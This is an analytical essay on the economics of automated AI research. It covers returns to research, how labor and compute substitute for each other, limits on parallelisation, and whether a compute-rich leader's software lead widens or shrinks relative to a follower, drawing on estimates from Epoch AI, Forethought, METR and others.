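At s = 1/2, the follower needs software 64 times as good as the leader's if r is 1.2, and about 4 times as good if r is 1.9. With less than that it falls steadily further behind, and with more it pulls away. Even if r were extremely high, the required software ratio a could not fall below 1/s, because the follower needs at least as many effective researchers as the leader. The table compares these figures with those from the earlier cases, using λ = 0.5 for speed and a 7-month compute doubling time for the lag.

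| Compute share | Speed at equal software | Eventual lag | Leader's software advantage if compute-bound, r = 1.2 | Software advantage the follower needs, r = 1.2 | Same, r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71% | 7 months | 2.3 times | 64 times | 4.3 times |
| 1/5 | 45% | 16 months | 6.9 times | about 16,000 times | 30 times |
| 1/8 | 35% | 21 months | 12 times | about 260,000 times | 81 times |

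If software improves threefold a year, a factor of 64 is nearly four years of progress and a factor of 4.3 is about 16 months. A developer with half the chips but more than a year's lead in software would not normally count as the follower, so in this case the leader's advantage can only grow unless something outside the equation interferes.

Whether a software lead grows or shrinks depends on the percentage by which monthly software improvements rise when the software level is 1% higher and chips and people stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues use this figure to define self-sustaining acceleration. If it is above 1, growth speeds up on its own and the lead widens, but if it is below 1, growth slows without more inputs and the lead shrinks. In the compute-bound case the figure is 1 − β, which is always below 1. Where labor replaces experiments, it is 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 whenever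 r is.

At σ = 1, a head start compounds only if (1 − w) × r is above 1, where w is compute's weight. Otherwise the ratio of the follower's software level to the leader's settles at s^(r/(1 − (1 − w)r)), where s is the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. With r = 1.2 and equal weights, a follower with half the leader's compute ends up with 12.5% of the leader's software level, compared with 44% if research is compute-bound. The follower lags by 7 months in both cases.

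If σ is slightly below 1, software may accelerate for a long time before research becomes compute-bound. During that phase the software gap widens much as it would with σ above 1. It narrows only after the leader nears its ceiling, and by then the leader may have used its advantage to change the compute ratio.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The most direct estimates of r for AI research come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI. The paper first compares growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort, in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, both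 include 1, so they do not settle whether progress would speed up or die down.

Their second method uses data from OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled each year. They estimate from OpenAI's budget that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. If software grows at a steady rate, r is its growth rate divided by the average growth rate of compute and staff, weighted by their shares of spending. With growth rates expressed as natural logarithms, r is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or 0.95.

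Both methods measure the effect of growing all research inputs together, but automation on a fixed stock of chips increases only labor. With σ = 1 and a compute weight of two thirds, Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. A follower's lag would then stay fixed, and neither side's head start would compound.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge limits in their data. Paper counts for language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in the transformer, which came from computer vision. Figures for one company leave out what it learned from academic research. Since academic inputs probably grew more slowly, including them would raise r. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

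Chan and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. Software and compute grew at the same time, and some software gains pay off only in large training runs. Part of the measured return to research may therefore be a return to having more chips, in which case r would be lower for a developer whose compute had stopped growing. The estimates also leave out progress after the first phase of training, and including it would raise r. Finally, they measure how efficiently models train, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently models run. Nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for training and running models.

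In a race between two developers, the follower's speed at equal software is s^λ, which depends on λ and not on r, the ratio of λ to β. The same data yield separate estimates of λ and β, which average 1.40 and 1.01 across the three fields. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio is more reliable than either estimate alone. Even a precise value of r, however, would leave the follower's speed uncertain. At s = 1/5, it would be about 11% of the leader's with λ = 1.40 and 45% with λ = 0.5.

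Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from similar evidence and adjusts it for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous. It estimates a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates after full automation. The adjustments are largely based on judgment, and Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers.

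### Limits on parallel research

Standard models assume that enough researchers can produce any speed of progress, even when λ is below 1 to allow for duplicated work. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI) that this is implausible. Many of the calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need to avoid duplication and learn from one another's results. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they don't shorten a series of steps that each depend on the last.

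Trammell therefore adds an input, the technology for dividing and recombining research work. Either this technology or the supply of researchers and chips limits useful effort, whichever is scarcer. If the technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves faster than the software frontier but more slowly than the supply of effort, runaway progress still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

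Such a ceiling would help the follower, because the developer with the most chips reaches it first. Suppose the leader can use only half of its research capacity, while the follower has a fifth as much capacity and can use all of it. The follower's effective compute is then 2/5 of the leader's. If both are above the ceiling, the follower loses nothing by having fewer chips, provided its methods for coordinating AI researchers are as good. The leader may well have better methods too, because they are products of research.

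AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, as Trammell acknowledges, because new copies can start with everything the others know. Automation could therefore raise the ceiling sharply, though it wouldn't remove it. There is almost no evidence on how high the new ceiling would be. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, until extra agents mostly duplicate work.

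A limit on speed would also keep a lead from compounding forever. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks it very unlikely that the time between one generation of AI and the next can shrink towards zero. Once generations arrive at a fixed minimum interval and each improves software by the same factor, software grows at a constant rate instead of accelerating. If the minimum is the same for both developers, the software ratio between them stops growing when the follower reaches that minimum, though by then the ratio could be very large.

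Software must also have a limit, because no algorithm can extract unlimited capability from a fixed number of calculations. Forethought guesses that the limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI able to automate all AI research, and models r as falling to zero on the way there. The leader slows down as it nears the limit, and the follower closes the gap in software. Only the difference in chips then remains, so a follower with a fifth of the compute has a fifth of the leader's A × T. With no new chips and λ = 0.5, a leader that took one year to approach the limit would get there about 15 months before this follower. A follower with half the leader's compute, if that is enough to count as a close rival, would get there 5 months after the leader.

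### Spending a larger fraction on research

The same formulas show how much a follower gains by moving chips from customers to research. In Gan's scenario, a developer spends 50% of its compute on making its models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. A follower that stopped serving customers could spend 95% on capability. If the leader kept the usual split, this would multiply the follower's effective share by 1.9, so s = 1/5 would become 0.38.

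With compute doubling every 7 months, the eventual lag falls from 16 months to 10. The lag shrinks by 6.5 months whatever the initial share s, because it depends on the logarithm of the share. Where labor replaces experiments and r is 1.9, the software advantage the follower needs to match the leader's growth falls from 30 times to 8 times.

But the follower can make this move only once, and the leader can cancel the gain by doing the same. If the lost revenue meant that the follower's compute doubled every 10 months while the leader's still doubled every 7, the gain would disappear in under two years.

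## What do measurements say about trading labor for compute in AI research?

How much a chip shortage sets a follower back depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, and on compute's weight in research. Epoch had to use a figure for σ from manufacturing, but Whitfill and Wu estimated it from AI companies' chips, staff and prices. They got two estimates from the same data, one in which labor easily replaces compute and one in which it hardly replaces it at all.

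### What companies bought as chips got cheaper

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. How much more compute companies buy per researcher in response shows σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If σ is above 1, compute takes a growing share of the research budget even as it gets cheaper.

As an equation to fit to data, the response is:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

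K is research compute, H is staff, w is pay and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted it to 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They gave each company its own constant to control for lasting differences between companies. They did not count AI systems as labor, which is a reasonable simplification for those years.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 2.58. When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

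The second version of the model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Each one becomes more expensive as training runs grow, and the runs grew so much faster than compute got cheaper that the price of an experiment rose faster than pay. Counting experiments adds the compute of training runs, T, to the equation:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

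The first version attributes the whole rise in compute per employee to falling prices because it allows for no other cause, while the second attributes nearly all of it to larger training runs.

The amount of labor a follower needs depends heavily on which estimate is right. Suppose it has a fifth of the leader's research compute, and labor and compute have equal weights. At σ = 2.58, it can match the leader's research effort with 2.2 times the leader's labor. At σ = 1 it needs 5 times as much, and at the manufacturing value of 0.71 about 350 times. At σ = 0, no amount of labor is enough if the follower's experiments must be as large as the leader's. Once the labor runs on chips too, even 2.2 times the leader's labor is hard to reach.

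Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute priced differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
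| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

If a company's researchers become more productive, it may pay them more and also give them more compute, and the data would then link pay to compute for reasons unrelated to substitution. The last row tries to remove this effect by using wages for skilled workers in the same place, which affect what a company must pay but probably not how it does research. This barely changed the results.

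The paper describes all these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate differs because it is below 1. It comes from the same 27 company-years with a different method of pricing compute. It is too close to 1 for the data to show whether σ is above or below 1, and with equal weights it would imply a limit on research speed of more than 300 times today's. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1, so the case for strong substitution depends on the older years and on one price series.

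The second column is steadier but less precise than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in their data as well as chance, the standard error on −0.10 rose from 0.18 to 0.42. A conventional 95% interval then extends to just above 0.7, so it does not clearly exclude even the manufacturing value.

### Research compute that nobody observed

None of the four companies publishes its annual research compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it by adding up the training compute of each company's known models and dividing by three. The factor of three comes from a press report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. They applied the same factor to every company in every year, and call the resulting estimate their coarsest variable.

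Epoch AI started from the same reported budget but reached a very different ratio. It combined research and training because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished them. The $1 billion was a charge spread over several years, which Epoch took to mean $2 billion of actual spending in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. Epoch then estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced over roughly a year cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total. The largest was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

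So most of what OpenAI called training counts as research here. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio based on OpenAI's definition of training and applied it to the compute used to train released models, which is much less than that definition covers. Their method puts research compute at a third of final training compute, while Epoch's puts it at about nine times final training compute, a 27-fold difference. Epoch's figures are uncertain too, since they come from documents shown to investors in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. Spending also overstates how much computation research used, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a long training run.

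If true research compute was always 27 times the estimate, each company's constant absorbs the difference and the estimate of σ is unaffected. But the estimate is biased if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over the decade. Suppose pay rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, and research compute fell tenfold relative to the largest training runs. The true raw-compute estimate would then be about 1.6. A 38-fold fall would bring it down to 1. Some fall in the ratio is plausible, because the largest training runs probably used a much smaller share of a laboratory's chips ten years ago, but nobody has published the figures.

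The near-frontier estimate is affected more. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, and the method fixes that ratio at one third. The regression therefore contains no information about changes in the number of experiments, which is the input whose effect it should measure. Algebraically, it reduces to a comparison of staff numbers with prices and training compute. The −0.10 means that companies with a given amount of training compute employed about the same number of people whether researchers were cheap or expensive relative to chips. That could be because labor and compute are strong complements, or because companies were hiring as fast as they could at any price. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio changed a lot, this estimate "could be badly wrong".

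Data from two Chinese companies give some idea of how much the ratio of other research compute to final-run compute varies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the disclosures that MiniMax and Z.ai made before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's. Other work therefore used about 3 times as much compute as final runs at MiniMax, 7 times at Z.ai and 9 times at OpenAI. All three ratios are far above one third, but the figures cover only about a year for each company.

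The raw-compute estimate also needs correcting for better software, which lets the same chips run more experiments of a given quality. This has made compute cheaper for research than its rental price indicates. If software and prices both followed steady trends, the corrected estimate is a weighted average of 2.58 and 1, with more weight on 1 the faster software improves. It would be about 1.4 with software tripling each year and pay rising 40% a year relative to the price of compute, and it stays above 1 whatever the rates. The near-frontier estimate needs no such correction, because better software makes experiments and final runs more efficient in the same proportion.

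The paper's own test favors the version that uses near-frontier experiments over the one that uses raw compute. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate went from 2.58 to −0.10. The test is weak, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong. The raw-compute version has better data.

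### What researchers expect

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated from guesses and a few poll questions that a tenfold cut in compute would slow capabilities researchers by a factor of about 2.5. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power, that power is log₁₀(2.5), or about 0.4. A follower with the same people and a fifth of the leader's research compute would then work at about 53% of the leader's speed.

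Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the same figure for frontier research by lowering their poll's median from 60% of normal speed to 40%. The agreement is weak evidence if both figures come from the same few polls.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the Gemini program would probably go about five times faster with ten times the compute. This implies that research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.7, so a follower with a fifth of the compute would work at about a third of the leader's speed. The magazine takes the guess as a sign that laboratories are short of chips rather than people.

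The two guesses are hard to reconcile if labor and compute are complements. Extra compute should then help less and less, so a tenfold increase should have a smaller exponent than a tenfold cut, but here it has a larger one. However, different people made these guesses, one about a whole program and the other, Greenblatt's, about research. A whole program includes final training runs, which need compute however skilled the staff are.

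The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant labor with limited compute might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. If "abundant" means unlimited, that range implies a σ between 0.5 and 0.81, assuming equal weights on labor and compute. If it means 1,000 times today's labor, a 20-fold speedup is also consistent with σ = 1 and a labor weight of 0.43. Such answers cannot determine σ unless the question specifies how much labor to imagine.

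### What the budgets imply

A company's spending on chips and staff is a more concrete form of judgment because it commits money. Cunningham and colleagues explain how this spending can indicate what each input contributes. Suppose a developer spends $2 on compute for every $1 on researchers. If the last dollar spent on researchers achieved more than the last dollar spent on chips, moving money from chips to researchers would produce more research at no extra cost. At the best division of spending, the last dollar achieves the same on both. Since 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more researchers, it must add twice as much research effort. Together, 1% more of both gives 1% more research effort, so compute accounts for 0.67% and researchers for 0.33%. Each input's share of spending therefore equals its elasticity, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input.

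In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill calculate compute's share of OpenAI's 2024 research spending in two ways. Comparing $1 billion of research compute with $700 million of salaries gives 59%. Counting only research staff, but including employee equity and a broader set of research spending, gives about 75%. They average the two to get the two-thirds weight they use for compute. Replacing the $1 billion with Epoch's figure of $5 billion for research and development compute, and keeping the same $700 million, gives 88%, though this leaves out employee equity.

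| Basis | Exponent on compute | Speed with a fifth of the research compute and the same staff |
|---|---|---|
| Median of six safety researchers | 0.22 | 70% |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 53% |
| OpenAI salaries and research compute | 0.59 | 39% |
| Gemini researcher | 0.70 | 32% |
| OpenAI, research staff with equity | 0.75 | 30% |
| OpenAI salaries and all R&D compute | 0.88 | 24% |

The rows based on budgets assume that speed is proportional to research effort. A parallelization exponent λ below 1 would lower the numbers in these rows, which might explain why they are higher than Greenblatt's. With a compute share of two thirds and λ = 0.6, the exponent for compute is 0.4, the value he guessed.

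The exponent for labor would then be only 0.2. Greenblatt assumed 0.6, reasoning that the exponents for labor and compute should add up to 1, and measured labor by how fast employees work rather than how many there are. A thousand times the labor makes research 63 times as fast with an exponent of 0.6, but only 4 times as fast with 0.2. So a good estimate of how much having fewer chips would slow research still leaves open how much more labor would speed it up.

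Spending shares can also mislead when a company can't buy as much of an input as it wants. If it can't find enough top researchers at any salary it is willing to offer, its budget understates their value. Similarly, a developer limited by export controls may spend modestly on compute even though one more chip could be worth far more to it than the price. This makes budgets a poor guide for the followers that matter most here. Cunningham and colleagues answer that even a badly divided budget shows what the company believes about its inputs, but this assumes the company is free to buy more of either.

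A share at one moment also cannot determine σ, which depends on how shares change when prices do. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year and staff grew 2.3-fold. Unless average pay rose by more than 60% a year, compute's share of the budget went up while compute was getting cheaper. The growth has continued. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, though that includes compute for customers. A σ above 1 would explain the rising share, but so would a σ below 1 if companies are really buying near-frontier experiments, which have been getting more expensive.

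### A change of several orders of magnitude

Since 2012, when a network called AlexNet started the current wave of AI, the compute available for experiments has grown by very roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the number of people doing frontier research has grown by three or four. Compute per researcher has therefore increased at least ten-thousandfold, and research has not stalled for lack of either researchers or compute.

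This is hard to explain if raw compute is the input and σ is well below 1. If σ is 0.71, as in manufacturing, and labor and compute matter equally today, then doubling the number of researchers in 2012, when each had a ten-thousandth as much compute, would have sped up research by only about 1.5%. Yet companies were competing to hire researchers at the time. If labor and compute instead mattered equally in 2012, then doubling compute today would speed up research by only about 1.5%, yet the largest companies in the world spend most of their research budgets on compute.

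The price of compute has fallen a great deal relative to pay, so companies should have been shifting towards compute even if the two are complements. But if they are complements, with σ below 1, the ratio of compute to labor changes by a smaller percentage than the relative price does. On the prices that Whitfill and Wu used for their main estimate, the ratio changed by a larger percentage.

The argument is much weaker against the near-frontier version. Training runs have grown along with the stock of chips, so a laboratory can perhaps run about as many near-frontier experiments as it could ten years ago. Effective labor has grown much less than headcount, since later recruits are on average less exceptional and large teams duplicate more work. If effective labor per near-frontier experiment rose tenfold, and labor and experiments mattered equally at the start, then at σ = 0.71 doubling the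 researchers today would still speed up research by about 20%. That is plausible, given that AI companies pay very high salaries and also complain of a shortage of chips.

A subtler objection applies to both versions. A laboratory with OpenAI's chips whose staff think at a tenth of the speed would surely progress much more slowly. If a tenfold slowdown reduces progress so much, it would be a strange coincidence for a tenfold speedup to add almost nothing, as though today's researchers happened to work at exactly the speed where the benefits run out. This objection is strong against a σ near zero but weaker against moderate complementarity. At σ = 0.71 with equal weights, the slow laboratory would progress at 24% of the normal speed and one with staff ten times faster at 240%, and neither figure is absurd or requires a coincidence.

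The history therefore rules out strong complementarity between labor and raw compute, but not between labor and near-frontier experiments. Whether a laboratory needs near-frontier experiments depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

### A test that avoids σ

Cunningham and colleagues think that nobody yet understands how people, AI systems and compute combine in research well enough to write down the production function, so they look for a quantity that matters whatever form the function takes. In their account, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, r, which they put at 1 because they think software and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The second is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. The third is how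 much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, each 2.7-fold increase in compute has added about 6.5 points, and they assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. The product is therefore above 1 if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, which gives their 15% threshold. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

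To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which gives their figure of 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to increase almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

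The 9% is more likely too high than too low. METR (2026) notes that the source of the fourfold figure recommends "a great deal of caution" in interpreting it. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Cunningham and colleagues put the gains in that survey at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point.

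More importantly, the fourfold figure describes people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. If labor has a weight of one third, quadrupling it multiplies research effort by 1.6, which is a gain of 3% a point. With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.6, the gain is 5% a point. Cunningham and colleagues mention that research should gain less than people's own tasks do, but they do not adjust the 9% for this. They also expect the figure to rise, since recent models have helped researchers far more than earlier ones did. If labor and compute are complements, that would work against the rise, because each further gain in labor is worth less while the number of experiments stays the same.

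### Experiments that would settle it

Randomly giving research teams different amounts of labor and compute, then comparing their progress, would measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. Using AI labor in place of people would be cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both would be cheaper still. Ho and Whitfill had earlier proposed randomizing researchers' compute budgets and testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They warned that only a few organizations have enough compute to run such tests at the frontier.

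Doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to distinguish between the possible values of σ. With equal weights, it would speed up research by 38% if σ is 0.71, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 47% if σ is 2.58. Managers can't judge progress that finely, and a trial would need a great many teams to detect the difference. With 100 times the labor, the speedups would be 3.9, 10 and 35 times, which even a crude experiment could tell apart. Experimenters can't give a team 100 times as many people, but they can easily give it 100 times as many AI agents. The design that Cunningham and colleagues offer as a cheap substitute might therefore be the better one, provided the experimenters keep the chips that run the agents separate from the chips that run the team's experiments.

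No trial or survey from 2026 appears to have varied labor and compute separately. METR's study of agents that try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, comes closest. It compares what agents and people achieve for the same money. People cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement, according to interviews with contributors. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars. Their budget covers both the chips they run on and the chips for their experiments, so we can't tell from the study which of the two ran short. Experiments on such a small model are cheap, so the agents more likely ran out of good ideas. The agents' results also come from a single run.

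Cunningham and colleagues also ask AI companies for historical data. Yearly figures for spending on experiments, on running AI researchers and on staff would be the most useful for estimating σ, because they would replace the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. The group knows of no data on what companies spend running AI researchers. It also wants staff numbers broken down by seniority and by role (researcher or engineer), and total research spending with an index of input prices, since compute gets cheaper every year, unlike labor. Companies have little reason to publish this voluntarily. Denain and Wu found stock market filings to be the best source so far, and expect more of these figures if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX list their shares.

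## Could automated researchers manage with fewer or smaller experiments?

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ depends on whether AI research needs near-frontier experiments. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in April 2025 that compute would limit AI research less than capital limits factories, and he revised his argument the next month. Later research on how algorithms behave at different scales has weakened parts of his argument.

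### Why laboratories may differ from factories

Davidson objects to Epoch's use of a σ of about 0.7 from manufacturing, partly because of limits in the data. In factory studies, the ratio of labor to capital usually changes about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the production function over such a range. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher when they cover longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that companies need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs, so extra labor helps little at first and more later. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make that adjustment in days or weeks, which would put σ close to 1 almost from the start.

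He also offers an extreme case in which a laboratory has unlimited AI researchers. They could work through the arithmetic of an experiment themselves, so the laboratory would need no chips for experiments, and labor could in principle replace compute completely. But AI researchers run on chips too, and a model uses far more computation to reason through another model's calculations than a chip uses to perform them. The example works only if we ignore the compute needed to run the researchers, which a developer short of chips is least able to do.

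Davidson also objects that factory data show the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. He expects compute to limit gains in quality and speed less than gains from adding researchers, because better researchers choose better experiments. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. This judgment is the main reason he estimates that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It is based on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a skeptic could believe the maximum speedup is lower.

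His highest-ranked objection is that progress needs only one route that avoids heavy compute. Researchers might extrapolate from small runs, build better software around existing models, or use models to produce training data for their successors. The usual formula, with σ below 1, treats research as limited by its scarcest input, but a developer that can choose among routes would take the one that makes the best use of abundant labor.

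This holds only if the routes are true alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system built with two algorithms, both necessary, whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two parts of a process use equal resources at first, and AI cuts one part's use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have limited room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs, where checking takes many. Growth would then speed up temporarily, until the parts that need the most resources limited further gains.

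Davidson concluded that compute was unlikely to stop an acceleration early on but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He gave a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, which he defined as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. At the normal rate of software progress, a tripling each year, that would take more than ten years. Anson Ho of Epoch AI disagrees with Davidson about how research works and expects strong compute bottlenecks, but in February 2026 he put the chance of progress on that scale at about 15%, which is within Davidson's range.

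### Do experiments get cheaper?

A developer whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Davidson therefore thinks the skeptics are wrong to hold the number of experiments fixed, because software progress would increase it while automation increased the amount of labor.

The main reply is that useful experiments get bigger too. Better software also improves the developer's best model, and experiments on a model only as capable as last year's may reveal little about how to improve this year's. If a useful experiment always takes 1% of the developer's compute, the developer can run only 100 at a time, however good its software becomes.

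Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of their compute. He adds that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments in 2025 than ten years earlier, yet he sees no slowdown. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite also imply this decline. With training runs growing four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run falls by between a sixth and a third each year.

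This rejoinder shows that progress doesn't depend only on the number of near-frontier experiments, but not that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips, because the experiments that were run kept growing. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suspects that Davidson overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed. A run on dozens or hundreds of top-end chips is small next to the training of GPT-4 but huge by the standards of a few years earlier, and he thinks such runs are probably enough to identify ideas that work at scale. If an experiment's usefulness depends on its absolute size, a decade of growing chip stocks made useful experiments more plentiful, and a freeze would end that increase.

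### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

Much of the argument about σ concerns a single moment. The elasticity describes how labor and experiments combine this month, and says nothing about how this month's discoveries change what researchers have to work with next month. A model of research on a fixed stock of chips can include both. Let γ be the extent to which software gains turn into more useful experiments, so that

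dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(A^γ × K, A × M)^λ

where K is the compute for experiments and M the compute that runs AI researchers, both constant. If γ = 1, doubling the software level doubles the number of useful experiments as well as the number of researchers. If γ = 0, only near-frontier experiments count, and better software adds none.

At γ = 1, both inputs grow in proportion to A, so F does too, and the right-hand side grows like A^(φ+λ). Progress then runs away if φ + λ is above 1, or equivalently if r, the return to research, is above 1. This condition doesn't depend on the elasticity σ, because even if labor and experiments were perfect complements, neither would become scarce relative to the other. Whitfill and Wu's much stricter condition for σ below 1, that φ itself must exceed 1, applies when γ = 0. Between these extremes, experiments eventually become the scarce input, and progress runs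 away if γ × r is above 1. That requires γ above 0.83 at r = 1.2, and above 0.53 at r = 1.9.

So a low σ doesn't rule out runaway progress, which also depends on γ, and nobody appears to have measured γ. There are reasons to expect it to be below 1. Experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers are trained models being run, and training and running may not become more efficient at the same rate. The rates might converge if experiments shift towards generating data, which also involves running trained models.

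The model also implies that past estimates of r are too high if better software was already reducing the compute that experiments needed, because researchers then had more input than the estimates count. Counting software gains as extra experiments, with γ = 1, lowers Ho and Whitfill's r for OpenAI from 0.95 to 0.58. At σ = 1, the lower r exactly offsets the benefit of experiments needing less compute, so the condition for runaway progress is the same for every γ. If σ is below 1, γ = 1 removes the ceiling, and the same condition applies. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute, their original r would have to exceed 3 to meet it.

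### Ideas that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at MIT, presents the evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. The revised version gives somewhat lower rates than the 2.5 and 1.5 times a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithms became about 3,360 times as efficient at the compute levels of notable 2023 models, or 2.1 times a year. For runs of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of that size, they became only about 20 times as efficient, or roughly 1.3 times a year.

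The group trained small language models of two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They measured how much compute each design needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much at a harder level. Extending the two curves to 2023 compute levels gives a gain of 352 times for an early transformer. Better rules for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. The other improvements in the tally together contributed a factor of 2.6.

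If this is right, much of what looked like steady discovery was a couple of ideas becoming more valuable as training runs grew. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the usual estimate of threefold progress a year, fitted statistical models to past systems and concluded that such effects were negligible. But the data are sparse, and compute and calendar time rise together in them, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

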